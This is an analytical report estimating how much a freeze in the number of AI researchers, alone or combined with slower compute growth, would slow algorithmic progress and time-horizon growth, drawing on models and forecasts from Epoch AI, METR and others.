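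This is weak evidence for a low labor share because the two cuts are not comparable. The question halved the rate at which computing costs fell, on a logarithmic scale, but it halved the amount of researcher effort rather than its growth rate. In the model, a field with half as many researchers in every year progresses just as fast as the original. With s at 0.33 and r at 0.95, its algorithms end up about 20% less efficient, which is tiny compared with a decade of exponential progress. Under the model, researchers would therefore rank below computing costs on this question even if labor were the more important input. Many respondents also answered 0% or 100%, which made Grace and colleagues suspect that some had misunderstood the question. The survey therefore provides little evidence about a workforce freeze, which would stop the growth of effort rather than halve its level.

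### Progress that comes with scale

Part of measured algorithmic progress probably comes from using existing innovations with more compute, though all of it has so far been counted as the product of research. Freezing the number of researchers would not stop this source of progress while training compute kept growing.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their small-scale experiments to the compute budgets of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since 2012. Replacing the older LSTM design with the transformer improved efficiency 352-fold, and a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more training data improved it another 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total gain, and both help more at larger scales. The other changes they counted contributed the remaining 2.6-fold gain.

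The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the design used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design. The series seems to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but it has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer, and so shows no progress by that comparison. The models improve each year only because they use more compute.

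Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how much this matters, using figures from an earlier version of the same research. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold with training compute growing as it actually did, but only 155-fold at a fixed, fairly small amount of compute. Those are increases of 3.5x and 1.9x a year, so about half of the growth rate came from scale. If the same share applies to the 3x a year that Ho and Whitfill used, research itself contributed a growth rate of about 0.55, and r falls from 0.95 to 0.48.

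Scale may have contributed even more than half. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 at perhaps 10-fold, though it relies on the same experiments. Gundlach and colleagues also treat the *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only part of the model for each word, as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two papers that found the gain grows with compute, reaching 7-fold and 20-fold at large scales.

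However, the 352x figure for the transformer is an extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. It depends on how quickly LSTMs improve with scale, which few people have studied, and better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. But when Gundlach and colleagues vary the key difference in scaling by 25% either way, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain. A more serious limitation is that all these figures cover only pretraining. Much recent progress came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which rewards a model for solving them. Forethought suspects that this technique also works better at larger scales but finds no conclusive evidence.

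Scale might also make discoveries easier. In Forethought's example, if nobody had yet invented the transformer, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 at today's scale, and a mediocre researcher would notice. Compute would then replace some of the judgment that good researchers provide. But a method that only works at large scale looks unremarkable in a small test, so somebody has to decide to use a lot of compute on it before knowing whether it works.

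### Why the historical record fits so many answers

Compute and staff grew quickly over the same years, so almost any division of the credit for algorithmic progress between them fits the historical record. The table applies Ho and Whitfill's growth rates to different labor shares.

| Basis for the labor share | s | r |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI budget, adjusted | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Ho and Whitfill's central estimate | 0.33 | 0.96 |
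| OpenAI budget, as reported | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the compute (hypothetical, λ = 1) | 0.60 | 1.07 |
| Central estimate with the shares swapped | 0.67 | 1.10 |

Every row reproduces algorithmic progress of 3x a year. The rows differ only in what they imply would happen if one input stopped growing and the other did not. That has never happened at a leading AI company for long enough to measure. To help estimate the effect, Ho and Whitfill suggest that a company give its researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare what they discover. This experiment would measure only the short-run effect of having less compute, and it would have to include runs large enough to be relevant to frontier models.

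OpenAI's figures cast some doubt on a constant labor share. If spending on compute grew at a log rate of 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85, average pay would have had to rise 57% a year for salaries to keep their share of the budget. If pay grew more slowly, the labor share inferred from the 2024 budget would be too high for 2025. The labor share could fall because chips are replacing people, as in the first version of Whitfill and Wu's model, or because larger models require more expensive experiments, as in the second.

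The staff counts are another weak point, because they cover all employees, including salespeople and lawyers. Their growth rate still matches that of researchers if researchers remain a constant fraction of employees. But AI companies gained hundreds of millions of customers in these years, and the number of staff who serve customers may well have grown faster than the number of researchers. If the number of researchers at OpenAI grew only 1.6x a year, the rate that Whitfill and colleagues cite for its whole staff, r would be 1.07 rather than 0.95. A freeze would also slow progress less, because the number of researchers would have been growing more slowly before it.

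Counting one company's staff also leaves out everyone else whose ideas it uses. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and came from computer vision research. Ho and Whitfill think that labor and compute probably grow more slowly at universities than at AI companies. If so, including academics would lower the growth of research input and raise r. Some of a company's hires also come from other employers in the field, which raises its headcount without adding anyone to the field, so the field's workforce is probably growing more slowly than the workforces of successful companies.

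These estimates also count better training data as algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which one carefully filtered dataset reportedly gave a tenfold efficiency gain, although most of the older web datasets in the same study were within a factor of three of one another. Researchers design such filters, but companies also pay outside experts to write examples and use existing models to generate more. This spending doesn't appear in employee counts and may not appear in experiment budgets. If purchased data produced much of the 3x a year, some of the gains attributed to researchers and experiment compute came from elsewhere, and a company that could no longer find researchers might still buy some of its progress.

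## How large would the slowdown be if compute kept growing?

With a labor share of about a third, a workforce freeze would eventually slow algorithmic progress by about a quarter, from 3x a year to 2.3x. Effective compute growth would fall by only about 11%, because training compute would keep growing as before. Both figures depend heavily on the labor share, and they assume that compute can keep making up for part of the missing labor however scarce researchers become.

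### The proportion of growth lost

Before the freeze, algorithmic efficiency grows at r × [(1−s) × g_E + s × g_L]. Afterwards g_L is zero, which leaves r × (1−s) × g_E. The proportion of algorithmic growth that disappears is therefore

s × g_L ÷ [s × g_L + (1−s) × g_E]

The returns to research (r) multiply the growth rate both before and after the freeze, so a field loses the same proportion of its growth whether its diminishing returns are steep or mild. This helps because estimates of r range from 0.4 to 2.0. The difficulty of finding new ideas (β) affects only how soon the loss arrives.

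Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for OpenAI were 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff. With s at 0.33, research input grows at a total rate of 1.15, of which labor contributes 0.28, so freezing staff numbers removes 24% of algorithmic growth. With s at 0.67, the freeze removes 57%.

If compute and staff grow equally fast, the formula reduces to s. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calibrates its model with both inputs roughly tripling each year, and cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. On those numbers, freezing staff numbers would remove about a third of algorithmic growth. The evidence in the paper fits the calibration only loosely, with total staff at leading companies growing 2x to 3x a year and the stock of AI chips 3.3x.

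METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note from February 2026, uses lower labor shares, from 0.12 to 0.35. It assumes the workforce doubles every year and compute grows 2.6x until 2029. METR describes the parameters as basically educated guesses, drawn from other forecasting models and asking around.

The table applies the formula to all these inputs. The losses are calculated from the sources' growth rates, and none of the sources published them. Every row starts with algorithms improving 3x a year and training compute growing 4x a year.

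| Growth before the freeze | s | Algorithmic growth lost | Algorithmic gain per year afterwards | Effective compute growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 3.7x, staff 2.3x (Ho and Whitfill) | 0.33 | 24% | 2.3x | 11% |
| Compute 3.7x, staff 2.3x (Ho and Whitfill) | 0.67 | 57% | 1.6x | 25% |
| Compute 3.3x, staff 2x (Cunningham and colleagues) | 0.33 | 22% | 2.4x | 10% |
| Compute 3.3x, staff 3x (Cunningham and colleagues) | 0.33 | 31% | 2.1x | 14% |
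| Compute 2.6x, staff 2x (METR) | 0.12 | 9% | 2.7x | 4% |
| Compute 2.6x, staff 2x (METR) | 0.35 | 28% | 2.2x | 12% |

The row with s at 0.67 deserves less weight because that value probably comes from the swapped shares. But 0.67 fits the historical record about as well as 0.33 does, so 57% is a useful high case. Most of the remaining variation also comes from s, since the growth rates differ much less between sources.

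The last column depends on how fast algorithms were improving before the freeze. If they improve only 1.6x a year, as Gundlach estimates, they contribute little to effective compute, and a freeze would reduce the growth of effective compute by 6% if s is 0.33 and by 14% if s is 0.67. Under Ho's guess of 10x a year, the reductions would be 15% and 36%.

If half of measured algorithmic growth comes from scale rather than new research, a freeze would remove about 12% of it rather than 24%.

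### How much longer progress would take

Once growth has settled at its new rate, a gain that took T years before the freeze takes T ÷ (1 − loss) years, where loss is the fraction of growth lost. At 3x a year, algorithms become nine times as efficient in two years. After a 24% loss of growth, the same gain takes 32 months instead of 24, and after a 57% loss it takes 56. METR's range of labor shares gives 26 to 33 months.

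The first two years after a freeze would go better than that, because growth slows gradually. With no duplication of work (λ = 1), the growth rate starts to fall at a pace of 28% a year if s is 0.33, and 57% a year if s is 0.67, and the decline then levels off. Solving the transition equation from earlier gives the level of algorithmic efficiency t years after the freeze, relative to its level at the start:

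A^β = 1 + (g0 ÷ g_new) × (e^(β × g_new × t) − 1)

The next table uses this result to calculate how long it would take to make a gain that used to take 24 months. It uses Ho and Whitfill's growth rates and sets λ to 1. It sets β to 1.05 for the lower labor share and 0.91 for the higher one, so that both cases reproduce progress of 3x a year.

| A gain that used to take 24 months | s = 0.33 | s = 0.67 |
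|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, starting at the freeze | 28 months | 37 months |
| Algorithms, after growth has settled | 32 months | 56 months |
| Effective compute, starting at the freeze | 26 months | 28 months |
| Effective compute, after growth has settled | 27 months | 32 months |

If researchers duplicate much of one another's work (λ = 0.5), the first ninefold gain in algorithms takes about 27 and 31 months instead of 28 and 37. The settled figures stay the same because they don't depend on λ or β.

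Overall progress would therefore fall only two to four months behind in the first two years, though the gap would widen afterwards. Five years after the freeze, algorithms would be about 83 times more efficient than at the start with s at 0.33, and 25 times with s at 0.67, compared with 243 times if growth had continued. In effective compute, the field would be about 5 months behind where it would otherwise have been with the lower labor share, and 11 months behind with the higher one. That delay might matter a lot to a company less than a year ahead of its rivals, but it is modest compared with the uncertainty in most forecasts of AI progress.

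### What a freeze would do to time horizons

Effective compute is an abstract measure. A time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, is easier to picture. Whitfill and colleagues assume that it depends on effective compute alone. The appendix in which they add human labor to the model gives the growth rate of the time horizon (g_Y) as

g_Y = ε × (g_C + r × [(1−s) × g_E + s × g_L])

The first term in the large brackets is the growth of training compute, and the second is the growth of algorithmic efficiency. The factor ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimated ε by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share nearly the same algorithms, so differences between them mostly reflect compute. The estimate is 0.454, so the horizon doubles when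 effective compute grows 4.6-fold.

With training compute growing 4x a year and algorithms improving 3x a year, the formula gives a horizon doubling time of 7.4 months. After a freeze, this would lengthen to 8.3 months if s is 0.33 and 9.9 months if s is 0.67. Horizon growth would slow by 11% and 25%, the same as effective compute growth, because ε cancels as r did.

The appendix's own inputs imply a smaller effect because OpenAI's staff grows only 1.6x a year in them. If training and experiment compute both grow at a rate of 1.3, freezing staff cuts horizon growth by 15% with the shares as printed and by 6% with the shares reversed.

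Horizons have recently grown faster than the 7.4-month doubling time in this calculation implies. Tadepalli uses a doubling time of 131 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2023, and attributes 46% of the growth to algorithms. If algorithmic growth fell by 24%, the doubling time would rise to 148 days, and if it fell by 57%, to 178 days. If AI systems could complete tasks that take a person one working day, then at the recent pace they would be able to complete tasks that take a working month (about 20 working days) 19 months later. After a freeze, once growth had settled, this would take 21 months with the smaller fall in algorithmic growth and 25 months with the larger one.

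These delays would be longer if ε falls as models grow, because each doubling of the horizon would then need more effective compute than the one before. A 20% slowdown would still make every doubling take 25% longer, but 25% of a longer time is more months. In the data from the two families, the horizon levels off a little among the largest models, although adjusting for how efficiently each model was trained removes part of the effect. The estimate also relies on only two families of models, neither near today's frontier.

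### When compute cannot replace researchers

The calculations so far assume that labor's share of research input is fixed, so each doubling of compute helps as much as the last. If compute and researchers are complements, a fixed number of researchers becomes an increasing bottleneck as compute grows. In the flexible formula from the previous section, compute and labor contribute to research input in proportion to γ × E^ρ and (1−γ) × L^ρ. When ρ is negative, a 10-fold increase in compute per researcher multiplies the ratio of compute's share to labor's share by 10^ρ, which is less than 1.

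METR reports that the AI Futures Model, a more elaborate forecasting model with 33 parameters, has a median ρ of −0.15. At that value, if compute's share is 0.67 at the time of the freeze and compute keeps growing 3.7x a year, the share falls to 0.59 after 1.8 years, when compute per researcher has grown 10x, and to 0.50 after 3.5 years, when it has grown 100x. With ρ at −1, the share would fall to 0.17 and then to 0.02 over the same periods, and further compute would be nearly useless for research.

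The table shows how this would change algorithmic progress, starting from 3x a year, with β = 1.05 and λ = 1. The fourth column gives the largest factor by which unlimited compute could multiply research input if the workforce stayed the same.

| ρ | Compute's share after 10x | Compute's share after 100x | Highest possible research input | Yearly gain after 2 years | Yearly gain after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
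| 0 (fixed shares) | 0.67 | 0.67 | No limit | 2.4x | 2.3x |
| −0.15 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 1,600x | 2.2x | 1.9x |
| −0.4 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 16x | 2.0x | 1.4x |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 3x | 1.7x | 1.2x |

Research input grew about 3.2x a year before the freeze, so with ρ at −1, even unlimited compute could add no more than one year's growth at that rate. With ρ at −0.4, it could add about two and a half years' growth, and with ρ at −0.15, more than six. In the last case, AI would have several years to start supplying research labor before the shortage of people became severe.

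Some of this slowdown would happen even without a freeze. Compute per researcher already grows by more than half each year, because companies have added chips faster than people. If compute and researchers are complements, compute's share is already falling. Compute per researcher would take about five years to rise tenfold without a freeze, and less than two years with one.

Even with strong complementarity, much of overall progress would continue. With ρ at −1, effective compute would still grow about 5x a year five years after the freeze, down from 12x, because training compute would still quadruple every year. In log terms, the growth rate of effective compute can't fall by more than 44%, because algorithms contributed only that share of it at the start.

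Whitfill and Wu's estimates fall above and below the range in the table. With their first elasticity, 2.58, compute's share would rise to 0.89 once compute per researcher had grown tenfold. Research input would then grow as fast as it did before the freeze, so the slowdown would be temporary.

In their second version, progress depends on the number of large experiments, which stays constant if the size of training runs grows as fast as experiment compute. Freezing the workforce would then have the same effect as freezing both compute and labor, and progress would fall from 3x a year to about 1.4x within two years. If training runs grew faster than experiment compute, the slowdown would be even larger.

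### Are researchers a hard bottleneck?

The main empirical argument for strong complementarity comes from other industries. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, by Tom Davidson, discusses an Epoch AI argument citing a study of US manufacturing that estimated the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital at 0.7, or a ρ of about −0.4. Davidson reports secondhand that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15. If AI research were like manufacturing, more compute would soon be a poor replacement for researchers.

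Davidson thinks ρ in AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. He considers abundant AI labor with fixed compute, which is the reverse of a workforce freeze with growing compute, so his arguments only partly apply here.

One of them concerns time. Estimates over longer periods tend to show weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because companies eventually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Researchers with plenty of compute could run broad automated searches where they now choose a few promising settings by hand. This argument also applies to a freeze, but less strongly. Davidson expects fast-thinking AI systems to reorganize research within days or weeks, but people would probably need years. Compute per researcher would grow a hundredfold in less than four years.

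He also argues that AI research has several routes to progress, and that companies can take whichever one depends least on the scarce input. If researchers were scarce, they would favor methods that use a lot of compute and little human attention. That seems right, and it is probably the best reason to expect the bottleneck to be mild.

Two of Davidson's other arguments don't help when the number of human researchers is frozen. He points out that economists' estimates cover adding more workers, but not having smarter or faster ones, as better AI systems would be. A frozen human workforce gains little from this. He also notes that better algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips, which relieves a shortage of compute. But in a freeze the scarce input is people, who still have to decide what the extra experiments should test and what their results mean.

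His warning about extrapolation applies equally to both situations. Economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies about twofold. Nobody has tested the formula over a hundredfold change, so the five-year figures in the table are much less reliable than the two-year ones.

Another approach is to ask whether the implied limits are believable. According to METR, one of the AI Futures Model's developers rejected fixed shares because they imply infinite progress when compute is infinite and labor constant. METR finds that implication less implausible than the developer did, and guesses that existing researchers with infinite compute could reach superintelligence in days to weeks, a speedup of 100x to 1,000x. But a finite speedup is evidence of some complementarity between compute and labor. With a labor share of a third and λ at 1, a limit of 100x to 1,000x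 corresponds to a ρ between about −0.24 and −0.16, close to the median METR was arguing against.

METR also defends fixed shares by arguing that the ratio of labor to compute changes only 10x to 100x in its forecasts, too little to affect them much. The change is this small partly because automation adds labor as compute grows. If the number of human researchers stopped growing before substantial automation, the ratio would keep falling as compute grew, and the choice of ρ would matter more.

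As a cheaper alternative to randomized experiments, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The answer for doubling both would measure duplication (λ), and the three answers together would help show whether the inputs are complements. If the inputs have fixed shares, the product of the two separate speedups equals the speedup from doubling both, and if they are complements, the product is smaller. Doubling is too small a change to reveal the difference reliably, because even with ρ at −1, the separate speedups would be about 1.2 and 1.5, for a product of 1.8 instead of 2, and no manager could guess that precisely. Asking about tenfold increases would work better, because the product would then be about 3.6 instead of 10.

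## When might researcher growth slow, and would compute slow with it?

Forecasters who give a date expect growth in the research workforce to slow between 2029 and the early 2030s. They expect compute growth to slow at about the same time or a little earlier. It is therefore unlikely that the workforce will stop growing while compute keeps growing at full speed, though that scenario is useful for isolating what researchers contribute. The dates are mostly guesses, since nobody publishes a count of the people who improve AI algorithms.

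### How fast the workforce has grown

OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 by March 2025, according to 80,000 Hours. Its staff grew 1.7x to 2.0x a year, depending on when in 2021 it had 300. Anthropic and Google DeepMind more than tripled their staff over the same period, and new companies entered the field.

Ho and Whitfill's figure for OpenAI, 2.3x a year, covers only the period after the release of ChatGPT. Whitfill and colleagues use Epoch AI's figure of 1.6x, which is hard to reconcile with the other numbers. At that rate, 300 employees in mid-2021 would have become about 1,700 by March 2025, not 3,000. Epoch AI's figure may therefore cover different years.

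The world's supply of researchers grows far more slowly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that all human research labor grows at most 4% a year, based on the work of Bloom and colleagues. They add that population growth, now about 1% a year and falling, ultimately limits how fast research labor can grow.

| What is counted | Growth per year | Time to double |
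|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff after ChatGPT (Ho and Whitfill) | 2.3x | 10 months |
| OpenAI staff, 2021 to March 2025 (Todd) | 1.7x–2.0x | 12–15 months |
| OpenAI staff (Epoch AI) | 1.6x | 18 months |
| Machine learning papers (Todd) | 1.4x | 2 years |
| All human researchers (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | 1.04x at most | 18 years |

Headcount data for 2026 are poor. Epoch AI notes a lack of recent figures for OpenAI and Anthropic. SaaStr, an industry blog, puts Anthropic at about 5,000 employees in spring 2026, while ontargetish's *Anthropic hits $30B revenue with 5,000 staff*, an undated web page, gives a range of 3,000 to 5,000. The same page puts OpenAI at 4,500 and reports a plan to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. If OpenAI reached 8,000, its staff would have grown about 1.75x a year since March 2025, roughly as fast as before. But the source is too weak to settle whether hiring has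 slowed.

Even a reliable headcount would be a poor guide to the number of researchers. Epoch AI analyzed job postings and found that sales and other customer-facing roles rose from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Much of the increase came from technical staff who help clients use AI, and their job titles can look like research or engineering. If Anthropic's total openings had doubled over the same period, openings for all other roles would have risen only 66%.

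Epoch AI's database collection *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. A fall in research openings should appear there well before headcount changes, but it could also mean that AI systems had taken over the work.

### When forecasters expect hiring to slow

Todd thinks the workforce can easily keep growing until the end of the decade, but that its growth will probably start to slow in the early 2030s unless AI can substitute for researchers by then. He argues that the number of people with the necessary talent is limited, so a workforce that has to double every one to three years will eventually run out of them.

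Nobody knows how large this pool is, but the date doesn't depend heavily on its size. Suppose AI companies now employ one in every thousand people who could do the work, and the pool grows 4% a year. If the workforce doubled every year, it would absorb the whole pool in about 11 years. If the companies now employ one in a hundred, it would take 7 years, so a tenfold error in the size of the pool moves the date by less than four years. If the workforce grew 1.6x a year instead, the same two cases would take 16 and 11 years. Growth would slow well before the pool was empty, because each new hire would be harder to find. These examples are therefore compatible with Todd's date, but also with one several years later.

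In a METR research note on research automation, Thomas Kwa assumes a much sharper change, with the number of researchers doubling every year until 2029 and then growing 10% a year. Kwa gives no separate argument for the date. Growth of 10% is close to a freeze. With a labor share of a third and returns to research of 0.95, it would add about 3 percentage points a year to algorithmic efficiency, compared with about 25 for a workforce that doubles every year.

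The third set of assumptions comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The group expects growth in compute, labor and other inputs to slow at some point because of limits on chip production, investment, recruiting and energy. In its simulations, growth in both compute and human labor slows over time. When the group lowered its projections for these two inputs at the leading AI company, its forecast date for an AI system that outperforms the best human programmers became about a year later. Because the group lowered both projections together, this result does not show the effect of slower hiring alone.

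### Why compute might slow at about the same time

AI companies pay for compute and researchers with the same money, so if investors lose confidence or revenue disappoints, they will rent fewer chips and hire fewer people. For this reason, Whitfill and colleagues consider it plausible that the two would slow together. Epoch AI describes the natural expectation that revenue growth of 3x or 4x a year cannot last in an industry this large. On this view, growth would fall to 2x a year, then 50%, then 20–30%, as products mature and most potential customers adopt them.

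A shortage of money may eventually slow growth in researchers and compute, but it had not done so by late 2026. According to Todd, revenue from frontier AI grew 3x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at a rate of 5.5x in the first nine months of 2026, reaching about $100 billion a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that compute spending was growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI.

Physical limits could slow compute growth even with plenty of money. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips, until recently used most of its advanced capacity for phones, so AI chip production could grow faster than total chip production by taking a larger share of it. Todd estimates AI chips now take about half. After one more doubling, further growth would require new factories, which need lithography machines from a single supplier, the Dutch company ASML. He thinks even if ASML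 made as many machines as it could, world chip production might grow only 20% a year from 2029. With chips becoming about 30% more efficient each year, compute would grow about 1.5x a year, compared with 3x to 5x recently.

AI companies have hired researchers in much the same way, by attracting people who might otherwise have worked at universities or elsewhere in the technology industry. This meant their workforce could grow far faster than the world's supply of researchers. Companies can grow this way only until they have a large share of the supply. They seem close to that point with chips, but it is much harder to tell where that point is for researchers.

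Electricity is another possible limit. Todd calculates that if AI chip sales stayed at their current level, the chips would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028. A further tenfold expansion by 2030 would raise their share to 40% or more. Enough power plants could be built in principle, but regulation or a shortage of skilled workers might delay them. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times as much for it if that brought new supply.

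Large projects also take longer to build. Whitfill and colleagues cite a 2025 Epoch AI analysis by Edelman and Ho, who argue that increasing lead times will slow compute growth. A chip factory or power plant takes years to complete, so somebody has to pay for it long before the revenue that would justify it arrives. Todd says their simple model agrees with the AI Futures Project's forecast of a gradual slowdown, and roughly with the trend in chip sales and OpenAI's own projections. But these forecasts share some evidence, and high enough revenue could shift all of them. TSMC spent only about $150 billion on factories and equipment over the past five years, a small sum for an industry that expects trillions in revenue.

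### What could separate the two

A shortage of money would slow growth in both researchers and compute, but a shortage of chips would not necessarily slow hiring. A company that could not buy all the chips it wanted might spend some of the remaining money on researchers who could make better use of the chips it had. A company that could not find enough researchers might instead buy more compute, and the result would be much like a case where the workforce stopped growing while compute continued to grow.

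An invasion of Taiwan is the clearest example of a shock to compute alone. Todd expects it would destroy most of TSMC's factories and stop the supply of AI chips, though companies could keep using the chips they already had. American companies would still have their researchers. In February 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 25% chance of an invasion before 2030. Todd also considers a deep recession, which would more likely reduce both hiring and chip purchases.

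Automation could separate the two as well, if companies stopped hiring programmers and spent the money on chips to run more AI.

Published forecasts differ on which input slows first. Todd expects compute growth to start slowing after 2028 and workforce growth a few years later. In METR's model, both slow around 2029, but workforce growth slows much more. Compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029, 2x in 2030, and about 1.7x by 2040, while workforce growth drops almost at once from 2x to 1.1x. METR's assumptions therefore come closest to a case where the workforce stops growing but compute continues to grow.

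With its inputs and METR's labor shares of 0.12 to 0.35, the growth of research input would fall by 33% to 44% between 2029 and 2030, before counting any labor that AI adds. Slower hiring would account for between a quarter and just over half of that fall. Slower compute growth could therefore matter as much as slower hiring, even in the model with the most abrupt slowdown in hiring.

### What slower compute would do to time horizons

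The main forecast by Whitfill and colleagues concerns such a slowdown. They start from two trends between 2019 and 2025: time horizons at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's compute for research and development grew exponentially.

Their main model leaves out researchers, which simplifies the earlier formula for the horizon. If training and experiments keep the same shares of total compute, the horizon's growth rate is

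g_Y = ε × (1 + r) × g_compute

Both growth rates were constant and r is constant in the model, so ε, which measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, must have been constant too. If ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Two trends that rise steadily over the same years are weak evidence that one causes the other. Whitfill and colleagues therefore tested one part of the model by comparing Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, using the same comparison from which they estimated ε. If ε is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope.

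A single slope explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points spanning about a 10,000-fold range of compute. Adjusting for how well each model divided its compute between size and training data raised the figure to 95%. Most of the horizons were estimates from other benchmarks, and the researchers measured Llama's less carefully than METR normally would. They call the results broadly consistent with the theory but not decisive.

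The test supports only the link between training compute and time horizon. It cannot show whether experiment compute drives algorithmic progress, because each family holds algorithms fixed. Researchers would contribute through that second link. The main model also excludes the possibility that AI researchers could greatly accelerate progress without more chips.

But leaving researchers out of the model matters less when compute and the workforce slow together. In the version that includes labor, halving both growth rates halves the growth of the horizon, whatever the labor share. The forecast can therefore also apply to a joint slowdown if both growth rates fall by the same proportion. If workforce growth slowed more sharply than compute growth, as METR assumes, the delays would be longer.

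Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by *The Information*, and assumed that compute would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards. On this path, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. AI systems that can complete one-month tasks half the time arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. Systems that complete them 80% of the time arrive seven years later than on the old trend.

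The delay is longer at 80% reliability because AI systems reach any given task length later at 80% than at 50%, so more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. If growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 would arrive one year late, and one due at the start of 2033 would arrive five years late. If the forecast assumes that extra compute becomes less useful at larger scales, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability increases from two years to seven.

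### How the forecast compares with 2026

Time horizons have since grown faster than the trend behind this forecast. Todd reports that by September 2026 the best models' time horizons had passed 16 hours at 50% reliability, longer than METR's original tasks could measure, and had reached about three hours at 80%. He estimates that they have recently doubled every four months.

The table shows when the horizon would reach a working month, about 160 hours, if it kept doubling at either rate from the September 2026 figures.

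| Milestone | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | August 2028 | October 2027 |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | January 2030 | August 2028 |

Even at the old rate, the first milestone would come before 2029. At the new rate, it would come before the projected slowdown in compute, so the slowdown could hardly delay it. The second would come at about the time the slowdown began. The projected delays of four and seven years therefore look too long for these milestones, though they could still apply to harder ones, such as projects that take a person several years.

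The recent acceleration is also a problem for the model itself. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four means 75% faster growth. If horizons grow in proportion to compute, compute growth must also have risen by 75%, for instance from 3.7x to nearly 10x a year. Epoch AI's figures for spending growth, 3x at OpenAI and 4x at Anthropic, are far below that even after allowing for cheaper computation, so something other than total compute must have contributed.

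Todd attributes the acceleration to reinforcement learning, which companies began to use on a large scale in 2024. It started as a tiny fraction of training compute, so it could grow much faster than the total. It now takes up most of that compute and can no longer outgrow it. If this explanation is right, the acceleration was partly a one-time gain, and horizons may again grow in step with compute. A forecaster at the AI Futures Project made the same argument in December 2025 and thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. Todd's October 2026 update still gives a doubling time of four months.

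AI tools may also have made researchers more productive. That would be harder to reconcile with the model, in which research labor plays no role. The time-horizon data alone cannot separate this effect from the effect of reinforcement learning.

### How long two years of progress would take

Todd estimates that if compute growth slowed to about 1.5x a year, progress that used to take two years would take three to five. If workforce growth also slowed dramatically, the same progress would take five to seven. He doesn't derive these ranges, but they can be checked with the steady-state formula.

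Suppose all compute grows 3x a year before the slowdown and 1.5x afterwards, and the workforce grows 2.3x a year and then stops growing. With s at 1/3 and r at 0.95, effective compute grows at a rate of 2.06 before the slowdown. That rate falls to 0.93 if only compute growth slows, and to 0.66 if the workforce also stops growing. Progress that would have taken two years at the earlier rate then takes 4.4 years (2 × 2.06 ÷ 0.93) in the first case and 6.2 years in the second.

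The next table adds a column for the time needed for the first such gain, which comes sooner because algorithmic progress slows gradually. That column assumes no duplication of work (λ = 1). The column for a higher labor share uses r = 1.10, as in the earlier estimates.

| What slows | First gain, s = 1/3 | Later gains, s = 1/3 | Later gains, s = 0.67 | Todd's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the workforce | 2.2 years | 2.3 years | 2.8 years | – |
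| Only compute | 3.9 years | 4.4 years | 3.6 years | 3–5 years |
| Both | 4.7 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years | 5–7 years |

Todd's ranges fit the lower labor share well. If the workforce kept growing 10% a year, as METR assumes, rather than stopping, two years of progress would take 6.0 years in a joint slowdown instead of 6.2, a negligible difference here. With the higher labor share, progress would take longer in a joint slowdown than he suggests.

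A freeze in the number of researchers delays progress more when compute growth has also slowed. Before compute slows, the growing workforce accounts for about 13% of the growth in effective compute, so a freeze alone makes two years of progress take less than four months longer. After compute slows, the same workforce growth accounts for 29% of the remaining growth, and losing it adds almost two years to the time needed for the same amount of progress. A hiring shortage in the early 2030s could therefore delay progress much more than the same shortage today, if chip production had already become the main constraint.

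The starting growth rate for compute is the least certain number in this calculation. Todd gives 3x a year for the total compute available to AI, but training compute has grown about 5x a year. If training and experiment compute had both been growing 5x a year before slowing to 1.5x, two years of progress would take 6.2 years if only compute slowed and 8.8 years if researcher growth slowed too. Todd's ranges fit a starting rate of 3x a year.

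## How much do AI systems add to research labor today?

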